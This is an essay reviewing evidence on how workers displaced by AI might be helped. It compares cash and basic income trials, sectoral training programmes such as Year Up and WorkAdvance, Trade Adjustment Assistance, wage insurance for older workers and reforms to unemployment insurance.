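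*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares many groups of people who do not work. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction by more than the loss of income can explain. Yet unemployed people's day-to-day mood is often about the same as that of people with jobs, partly because they have more time for things they enjoy. In a Danish study of plant closures, mortality was 79% higher among displaced workers in the year they lost their jobs, and still 11% higher 20 years later, despite Denmark's generous benefits.

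Psychologists disagree about why unemployment causes distress. Marie Jahoda argued that it comes mainly from losing things that work provides unintentionally, such as a timetable, status and a shared purpose. David Fryer blamed the loss of income, which makes it hard to plan or control one's life. An Australian study testing both ideas found that financial strain was the strongest predictor of distress, but that status, structure and purpose also mattered. A high enough basic income could therefore relieve the largest single cause but leave others in place.

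Retirement seems to contradict the idea that everyone needs a job, since more than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. However, the 20% to 30% of workers who feel forced into retirement do much worse, and their experience resembles unemployment. Unemployed people can also become happier on reaching retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same and the only change is that nobody expects them to work any more. This suggests that part of the harm of joblessness comes from breaking a social norm. That part might shrink if most people stopped working, but it would probably remain if AI displaced only some people while their neighbours kept their jobs, as has happened so far.

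Lottery winners show how people respond to extra money when they can still choose to work. In American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% kept working, although many took more time off. This should reassure anyone who fears that a basic income would end work, but it is less reassuring for people who, like a translator whose clients all use AI, may have no job to return to.

Chan and colleagues conclude that payments alone are "valuable but highly insufficient". That is a fair reading, but it does not mean that everyone needs a full-time job. Older people who volunteer for an hour or two a week report benefits, and a society with little paid work could organise more volunteering. This evidence comes mostly from people who have finished a career, so it may not apply to a 25-year-old who never started one.

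### Whom the trials leave out

Most trials end after a few years, and their participants know this. Nieswandt points out that few people would quit a job for a temporary payment, which suggests that the trials underestimate how much a permanent one would reduce work. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients took more steps to find jobs in the final year, as the payments neared their end. The Denver experiment offered a small group payments for 20 years, which might have settled the question, but the organisers abandoned that part.

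The trials also select who takes part. More than 100 American cities and organisations have run pilots like the one in Shaw's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*, which paid $528 a month to 100 self-employed people with low incomes. Results for poor participants are weak evidence of how an accountant would respond. Nobody in the trials pays a new tax to fund the payments, so they also don't measure the effects of taxes on work, saving and skills that the simulations estimate.

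The trials did not select people displaced by machines, which is their most serious gap as evidence for the automation argument. OpenResearch's trial excluded everyone over 40, although older workers have the most trouble after losing a job. Its $1,000 a month raised the average participant's household income by about 40%, but would replace less than a quarter of a $50,000 wage. Finland's trial covered unemployed people but did not separate those who had lost work to automation from the rest.

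The AI Dividend, a programme run by two non-profits, gives $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 people who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI, according to BIEN (2026), an international network that promotes basic income. The organisers began with $300,000, enough for 25 people, and want AI companies to pay for a larger programme.

It may help the people it reaches, but it is too small for researchers to measure its effect on employment. Suppose they compared 50 recipients with 50 similar people who received nothing, and about half of each group would have found work anyway. The margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, nearly five times the effect in the OpenResearch trial.

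## Retraining and insurance for displaced workers

The cash trials mostly left out older displaced workers, such as a 50-year-old machinist whose plant closes and who can find few other employers that will match the old wage. Critics of a basic income want governments to help such people with training, better unemployment insurance, or wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Governments have tried all three, so there is direct evidence on each.

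### What a lost job costs

In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left shrinking firms suffered lasting losses averaging 25% of their annual earnings. In 2011 Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the next two decades if national unemployment was below 6% at the time. They put the loss at 2.8 years' earnings if unemployment was above 8%. For someone earning $50,000 a year, those losses would be $70,000 and $140,000.

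Most displaced workers find another job in a reasonable time. But according to *The Case for Wage Insurance* (LaLonde, 2007), the new job often pays much less if the worker had spent many years with the old employer. Unemployment insurance doesn't cover this loss, because the payments stop when the person goes back to work. A basic income of $12,000 a year would roughly make up for a 25% loss on a $50,000 salary, before counting the taxes to fund it.

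### The national trial

The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 set up the main federal training programmes for American adults. They served about 7 million job seekers for $1.8 billion, or roughly $260 each, so most people got only light help. Between November 2011 and April 2013, the research firm Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to one of three groups. The first could use basic services, such as workshops and rooms for job searches. The second could also get one-to-one help from staff. The third could get both and apply for money for a training course. The researchers had also picked the areas at random, so the results apply to the whole country.

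Mathematica's trial report, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018), found that one-to-one help raised earnings, but that also offering funded training added little over the 30 months it covered. Wilson (2019), writing for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for training, objects that the trial was never designed to determine whether vocational training works and reached no conclusion about it.

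The objection is partly right, because people without the offer could still find a course elsewhere. Suppose 45% of people with the offer take a course, compared with 35% of those without it. If a course raises earnings by 15%, average earnings in the two groups will differ by only about 1.5%, which even a large trial can miss. But a government deciding whether to spend more on the same courses needs to know what the extra money achieves, and the trial tests that.

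The follow-up may also have been too short. *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber's meta-analysis of more than 200 evaluations, found that programmes for job seekers had almost no effect on average at first but larger effects two to three years after they ended. These later gains were larger for programmes that built skills than for others. A trainee gives up earnings during the course and starts again at the bottom of a new occupation, so an early measurement includes most of the cost and little of the benefit.

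### Training for one industry

Sectoral training has much better results. A provider trains people for jobs in one industry, designs the course with local employers, screens applicants, and helps graduates find work and keep it. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations of such programmes, with 6,465 participants in all. The table covers three of those evaluations.

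| | WorkAdvance | Year Up | Project QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the trial | Over 2,500 | Over 2,500 | About 400 |
| Who takes part | Low-income adults | People aged 18 to 24 without a degree | Low-income adults, mostly Hispanic women |
| Target jobs | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport, environmental clean-up | IT, business and finance | Health care |
| Length of training | 2 to 32 weeks | A year, half of it an internship | One to three years |
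| Earnings gain in year 2 | 14% | 39% | None, as most were still studying |
| Latest earnings gain | 12% after six years | 34% in year 5 | 15% in year 11 |
| Cost per person | $4,459 to $7,527, depending on the provider | $23,135 | About $10,500, plus college costs |

A fourth evaluation, with 1,014 people at three established programmes, found an earnings gain of 29% in the second year. For comparison, Job Corps and two other American programmes for young people raised earnings by less than 10% after three or four years.

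The gains usually exceed the costs, though not always quickly. People offered a place at Per Scholas, a New York provider of IT training that took part in WorkAdvance, earned an extra $28,661 over five years, more than six times the net cost. Year Up cost $23,135 per person and produced benefits of $38,484 in five years. Project QUEST takes about nine years to pay for itself.

### Better jobs for people who pass the tests

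Participants earned more mainly because they got better-paid jobs, and only a little because more of them had jobs. After 18 months, 46% of the Year Up group were in jobs paying at least $15 an hour, compared with 15% of the control group. WorkAdvance raised the share of people in work by about five percentage points after two years. That difference had disappeared by the fifth or sixth year, but the earnings gain remained.

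The choice of industry matters a great deal. St. Nick's Alliance, another WorkAdvance provider, trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up. It got many of them into that work, but they earned little more than the control group because the industry paid no better than the jobs they would have found anyway.

Katz and colleagues suggest that employers provide too little training in skills that rival firms also want. If a firm spends $5,000 teaching a technician to run a standard computer network, a competitor can hire that technician for a slightly higher wage and pay nothing for the training. A public or charitable programme loses nothing when a trainee changes firms, and a recognised certificate lets the worker use the skill at many of them. The gains from these programmes have lasted as long as anyone has measured them, which fits this explanation better than the idea that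 programmes exploit brief shortages.

Help with finding a job does not seem to be enough on its own. Staff at two of the WorkAdvance sites at first tried to place about half the participants in jobs before training them, but were disappointed with the results and switched to training first. People who enrolled after the switch tended to gain more, though the difference could be due to chance.

Providers screened applicants before the trials began. Depending on the course, people had to read and do maths at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, or hold a high school diploma. Some had to pass a drug test, and all had to attend interviews and introductory sessions, which filtered out the less motivated. The researchers divided people into groups only after this screening, so the control group was equally able and motivated, and the gains come from the programme. But the trials cannot show what the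 courses would do for people who were screened out.

### When others copied the model

Training a million people at Year Up's cost per person would take about $23 billion, less than 1% of the $3.7 trillion a year that Bourne estimates for a basic income of $1,000 a month. Money is therefore not the main obstacle to expanding such programmes, but they may not work as well for many more people.

WorkAdvance partly tested whether the model could spread. Per Scholas had years of experience and raised earnings by 26% in the second year. Two other providers built almost entirely new programmes, and their participants also gained, but by less. In Illinois, a new programme for manufacturing jobs raised earnings by 28%. Three newer health care programmes produced no detectable gain within three years. Their participants received hardly more training than the control group, and the jobs they trained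 for seem to have paid less than those Project QUEST trained people for. The model can spread, but a programme that adopts it only in name, without adding much training or choosing well-paid work, is likely to fail.

AI makes it less certain that these programmes will keep working. Year Up prepares young people for entry-level work in IT and finance, and American firms now hire fewer young people for this kind of work. WorkAdvance enrolled its participants between 2011 and 2013, long before language models could write a program or answer a customer. Per Scholas has adapted to new technology before, teaching computer repair in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills a decade later, and it raised earnings substantially both times. It can do so again only if employers still want beginners in some part of the industry.

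Most participants in these trials were also poor people looking for a first decent job, rather than long-serving workers who had lost a good wage. A 14% gain means more to someone earning $15,000 than to a machinist whose pay has fallen from $60,000 to $40,000. It would raise the machinist's pay to $45,600, still $14,400 below the old wage.

### Retraining workers who lost jobs to trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which dates from 1962, was the American government's main programme for people who lost jobs to imports or offshoring. It paid for retraining and extended people's unemployment insurance while they trained. From 2001 to 2016, the median recipient got about $7,500 a year for courses and $15,000 a year in extended insurance.

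*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) measured the programme's effects using records of about 300,000 displaced workers. Approval went to people from the industries that imports had damaged most, so a simple comparison with rejected workers would be misleading. It would show approved workers later earning $964 a year less.

Hyman therefore used differences between the government investigators who decided each case. Some approved many more applications than others, and officials assigned cases mainly by workload, so which investigator a worker got was nearly random among workers from the same industry. Suppose lenient investigators approve 80% of cases and strict ones 50%, and workers with lenient investigators later earn $1,500 a year more on average. Only 30 in every 100 workers would be approved by a lenient investigator but rejected by a strict one, so approval must raise those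 workers' earnings by about $5,000 a year on average ($1,500 ÷ 0.3).

Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. After ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers without approval. A third of this gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. Trained workers from areas with high unemployment gained almost twice as much as those from elsewhere, and they were much more likely to move to another region or industry. This is good evidence against the premise that displaced workers cannot move into other work.

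However, the yearly gain shrank over time, and by the tenth year approved workers earned no more than the others. The gains faded only in states where training was short. Hyman concludes that short vocational courses taught skills that employers wanted at the time but later became outdated. Someone who retrains at 55 may benefit until retirement, but someone who retrains at 30 may have to retrain three more times, and sooner if AI makes skills outdated faster.

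The result applies only to borderline cases, where the decision depended on the investigator, and it measures the combined effect of training and longer insurance. Hyman argues that the training caused most of the lasting gain, because the gains depended on how long people trained and because approval did not lead workers to delay looking for jobs.

An earlier evaluation, published by Mathematica in 2012, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared participants with similar unemployed people and estimated that the programme cost society $53,802 more per participant than it returned. But it followed workers for only four years, and many of them finished training during the worst recession in decades. Hyman's method accounts better for hidden differences between the groups, and its ten-year follow-up gives the benefits time to appear. Even so, Hyman estimates the return to society at only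 0% to 9.1% a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund the programme harm the economy, and the extra tax trainees pay does not cover the programme's cost.

### The people the programme missed

The greater failure of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers displaced by imports, was that it reached so few people. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that officials approved no applications until 1969, seven years after Congress passed the law. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Yet from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Unions called it "burial insurance". Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

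Much of the trouble came from the requirement to prove that trade had caused the layoff. Proving that AI had caused one would be harder. Trade investigators could look for falling sales and rising imports, but a firm that cuts its support staff after buying an AI system may also have lost customers, moved work to the Philippines or hired too many people in the pandemic. Economists with payroll records for millions of people still disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated, so an official is unlikely to determine within weeks whether it caused the layoffs at a single office.

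Leibenluft therefore thinks most of the help should be available to all displaced workers, whatever caused their job loss. It would also be odd to give a lawyer replaced by AI more generous support than a cleaner who lost a job for another reason. Advocates of a basic income make the same point about proof and eligibility, but that point supports any programme that helps people regardless of why they lost their jobs.

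### Wage insurance for older workers

Card and colleagues found that programmes for job seekers work less well for older people, who have fewer years to use new skills. The trade programme exempted workers aged 50 or over from training. If they took a job that paid less than their old one, the government paid up to half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone whose annual pay fell from $40,000 to $30,000 would have received $5,000 a year.

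Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. The two groups should be almost identical except in their eligibility for wage insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To correct for this, they used workers from plants whose applications had failed. These workers could not get wage insurance at any age, so any change in their employment at 50 must have other causes.

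The study covers 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. That was a gain of about 26% over the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify.

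Workers eligible for wage insurance earned more because they went back to work about three months sooner. They did not find better jobs, move to growing industries more often or stay longer with the new employer. At least at age 50, there is no sign that the insurance helped people start again in a new field, as supporters had hoped, or pushed them into poor jobs, as critics had feared.

Wage insurance also paid for itself, because the government's savings on unemployment benefits and its extra tax revenue together exceeded the payments. The result might not hold if the programme covered a large share of displaced workers, since they would compete for the same jobs.

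The comparison may make wage insurance look better than it is. Workers just under 50 had to train if they wanted extended benefits, so some of them were in class while the older group was earning. The gains from training come late, and four years may be too soon to see them. Hyman, Kovak and Leive used a model of job search to test whether their result depended on the younger workers' training option, and concluded that it did not.

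Evidence from other countries is weaker. In Germany, displaced workers aged 50 or over could claim half of the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30% in the second. Few did, partly because they had to apply before starting the new job, and telling people about the scheme in an experiment hardly raised take-up. As a result, the estimates of its effect vary too widely to be useful. In Canada, a more generous payment had only modest effects, because people had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. In the American programme, more than 40% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than that. A Norwegian reform that let people keep some disability benefit when they returned to work also paid for itself, which suggests that the American result was not due to chance.

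### Training for jobs that AI can do

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, provide the first national evidence on retraining people from jobs that AI could affect. They started with 1.6 million periods of government-funded training between 2012 and 2023, and knew the trainee's earnings and occupation before and after training for about 108,000 of them. They matched each of these trainees to a similar person from the same broad occupation who had received only help finding a job.

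The economists scored occupations by how well machine learning could do their tasks, and called the top half exposed. One of them told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common exposed trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, while movers and packagers were among the least exposed. Trainees from exposed jobs earned about $1,470 (14%) more per quarter than their matches, a gain about 25% smaller than for trainees from less exposed jobs.

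Trainees who aimed for occupations themselves exposed to AI gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than exposed workers in general. The popular advice to retrain for work with AI therefore seems worse, on average, than the advice to move away from it. But in 25% to 40% of occupations, workers who trained typically moved to jobs that were better paid and more exposed.

In the revised version, which covers 1.9 million periods of training up to 2024, the gain for workers from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed work, and to a smaller extent to courses in skills that complement AI.

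These estimates probably overstate the gains from training. People were not assigned to it at random, and those who persuade a caseworker to fund a course may be more determined than those who don't. The study follows earnings for only three quarters after the course. Its main exposure score dates from 2017, so it partly captures older kinds of automation, such as self-service checkouts. The records end before AI agents came into wide use.

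The results seem hard to reconcile with the national trial, which found little benefit from the same kind of funding. Timing may explain part of the difference. The trial enrolled people when unemployment was high, and Hyman and colleagues find that the gains came mostly in recent years, when employers were short of workers. They suggest that a certificate helps applicants more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject.

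This conflicts with Card and colleagues' finding that programmes succeed more often in recessions. It also seems to conflict with Hyman's earlier finding that training was worth most in areas with high unemployment. But trainees in those areas were also much more likely to leave their region or industry, so many of them probably found better jobs elsewhere, and leaving does not help when jobs are scarce everywhere.

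### Repairing unemployment insurance instead

Some economists would rather start with unemployment insurance, which already exists. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the case that it covers every industry in all 50 states, so nobody has to guess whom AI will hurt. Such guesses can be badly wrong. A decade ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, but the profession is now more popular than ever, and a special subsidy for displaced radiologists would have been wasted.

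The article accepts that unemployment insurance needs improvement. Many people do not qualify, and some waited months for their money during the pandemic. The article does not say which rules to change, but the 26-week limit on benefits in most states is an obvious candidate, because many displaced workers need longer than that to find a job.

The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards also wants a new unemployment programme in place of a basic income, but doubts it would be enough. In *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income* (Miami Herald, 2026), Edwards argues that losing a good job is frightening because the remaining jobs are so much worse. They pay less, their hours and income vary from month to month, and many come without health insurance or sick leave. Edwards would raise labour standards, make it easier to form unions, and have the government provide childcare and health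 cover. These measures address the lasting loss of pay that unemployment insurance does not cover, and they would help people who never lost a job, but they would do less for someone who cannot find any work.

The best reply to the case for insurance is a reader's comment below The Argument's article, which points out that a student who never got a first job, or someone who quit to try contract work, would receive nothing. A government could remove the requirement of past employment, the time limit and the duty to look for work, but the reader says the result would be a basic income.

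The complaint about gaps is right, and the evidence on AI makes it more serious. The Argument cites research on telephone operators, whose work was automated in the last century. Existing operators suffered, while later generations found other occupations. Insurance suits that pattern well, but so far AI seems to be doing the reverse. Experienced workers are keeping their jobs, while firms are hiring fewer beginners, who have no insurance to claim.

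A flat allowance for anyone looking for a first job would close part of the gap without paying the great majority of adults, who have work. The self-employed are harder to cover, because a tax office cannot easily tell whether a translator's income fell because she lost clients or because she chose to work less. Wage insurance for freelancers would require that distinction, while a basic income would not, because everyone receives it.

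Many exposed workers may also need only short-term help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations on traits that make changing jobs easier. Of the 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 23.9 million have an above-average capacity to adapt. Nearly 11 million do not, and they have the strongest claim on training and longer insurance. The score measures how well people could move to other jobs if those jobs exist.

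### When the vacancies run out

Training has worked best for people who have basic reading and maths, are willing to spend months on a course, and live within reach of employers who need the skill. Card and colleagues also found larger effects for women and the long-term unemployed. Training has worked less well for people near retirement, who gain more from wage insurance, and nobody has shown that it works for people who fail the entry tests. It also does little for people whose course leads to a job that pays no more than one they could already get.

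All these results come from economies with unfilled jobs. Suppose a city has 100 displaced clerks and 20 vacancies for hospital technicians. If researchers run a trial that trains ten of the clerks, all ten may get jobs, and the researchers will report a success. They will also count those ten jobs as a gain even if the hospital would otherwise have hired ten other people. If the city then trains all 100 clerks, at least 80 will finish the course without a technician's job.

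Katz and colleagues describe a French experiment that varied how many young job seekers in each area received help finding work. Those who got help took some of their jobs from those who did not, but only where unemployment was high. Sectoral programmes reduce this problem by training people for occupations in which employers are short of workers. A trained worker then fills a post that would have stayed empty, and the economy produces more.

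If AI removed most skilled vacancies, that choice would disappear, and longer or better courses would not restore it. Wage insurance would stop helping too, because it pays only people who have found a job. Unemployment insurance could continue, but requiring weekly job applications would serve no purpose. It would also give former employees an income that people who had never worked could not get. The case for an unconditional payment would then be much stronger.

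Vacancy figures are therefore useful alongside unemployment figures. Better training can help if skilled jobs stay open for months while displaced workers fail to get them. But if employers stop advertising those jobs, the government will be funding courses for work that isn't available.
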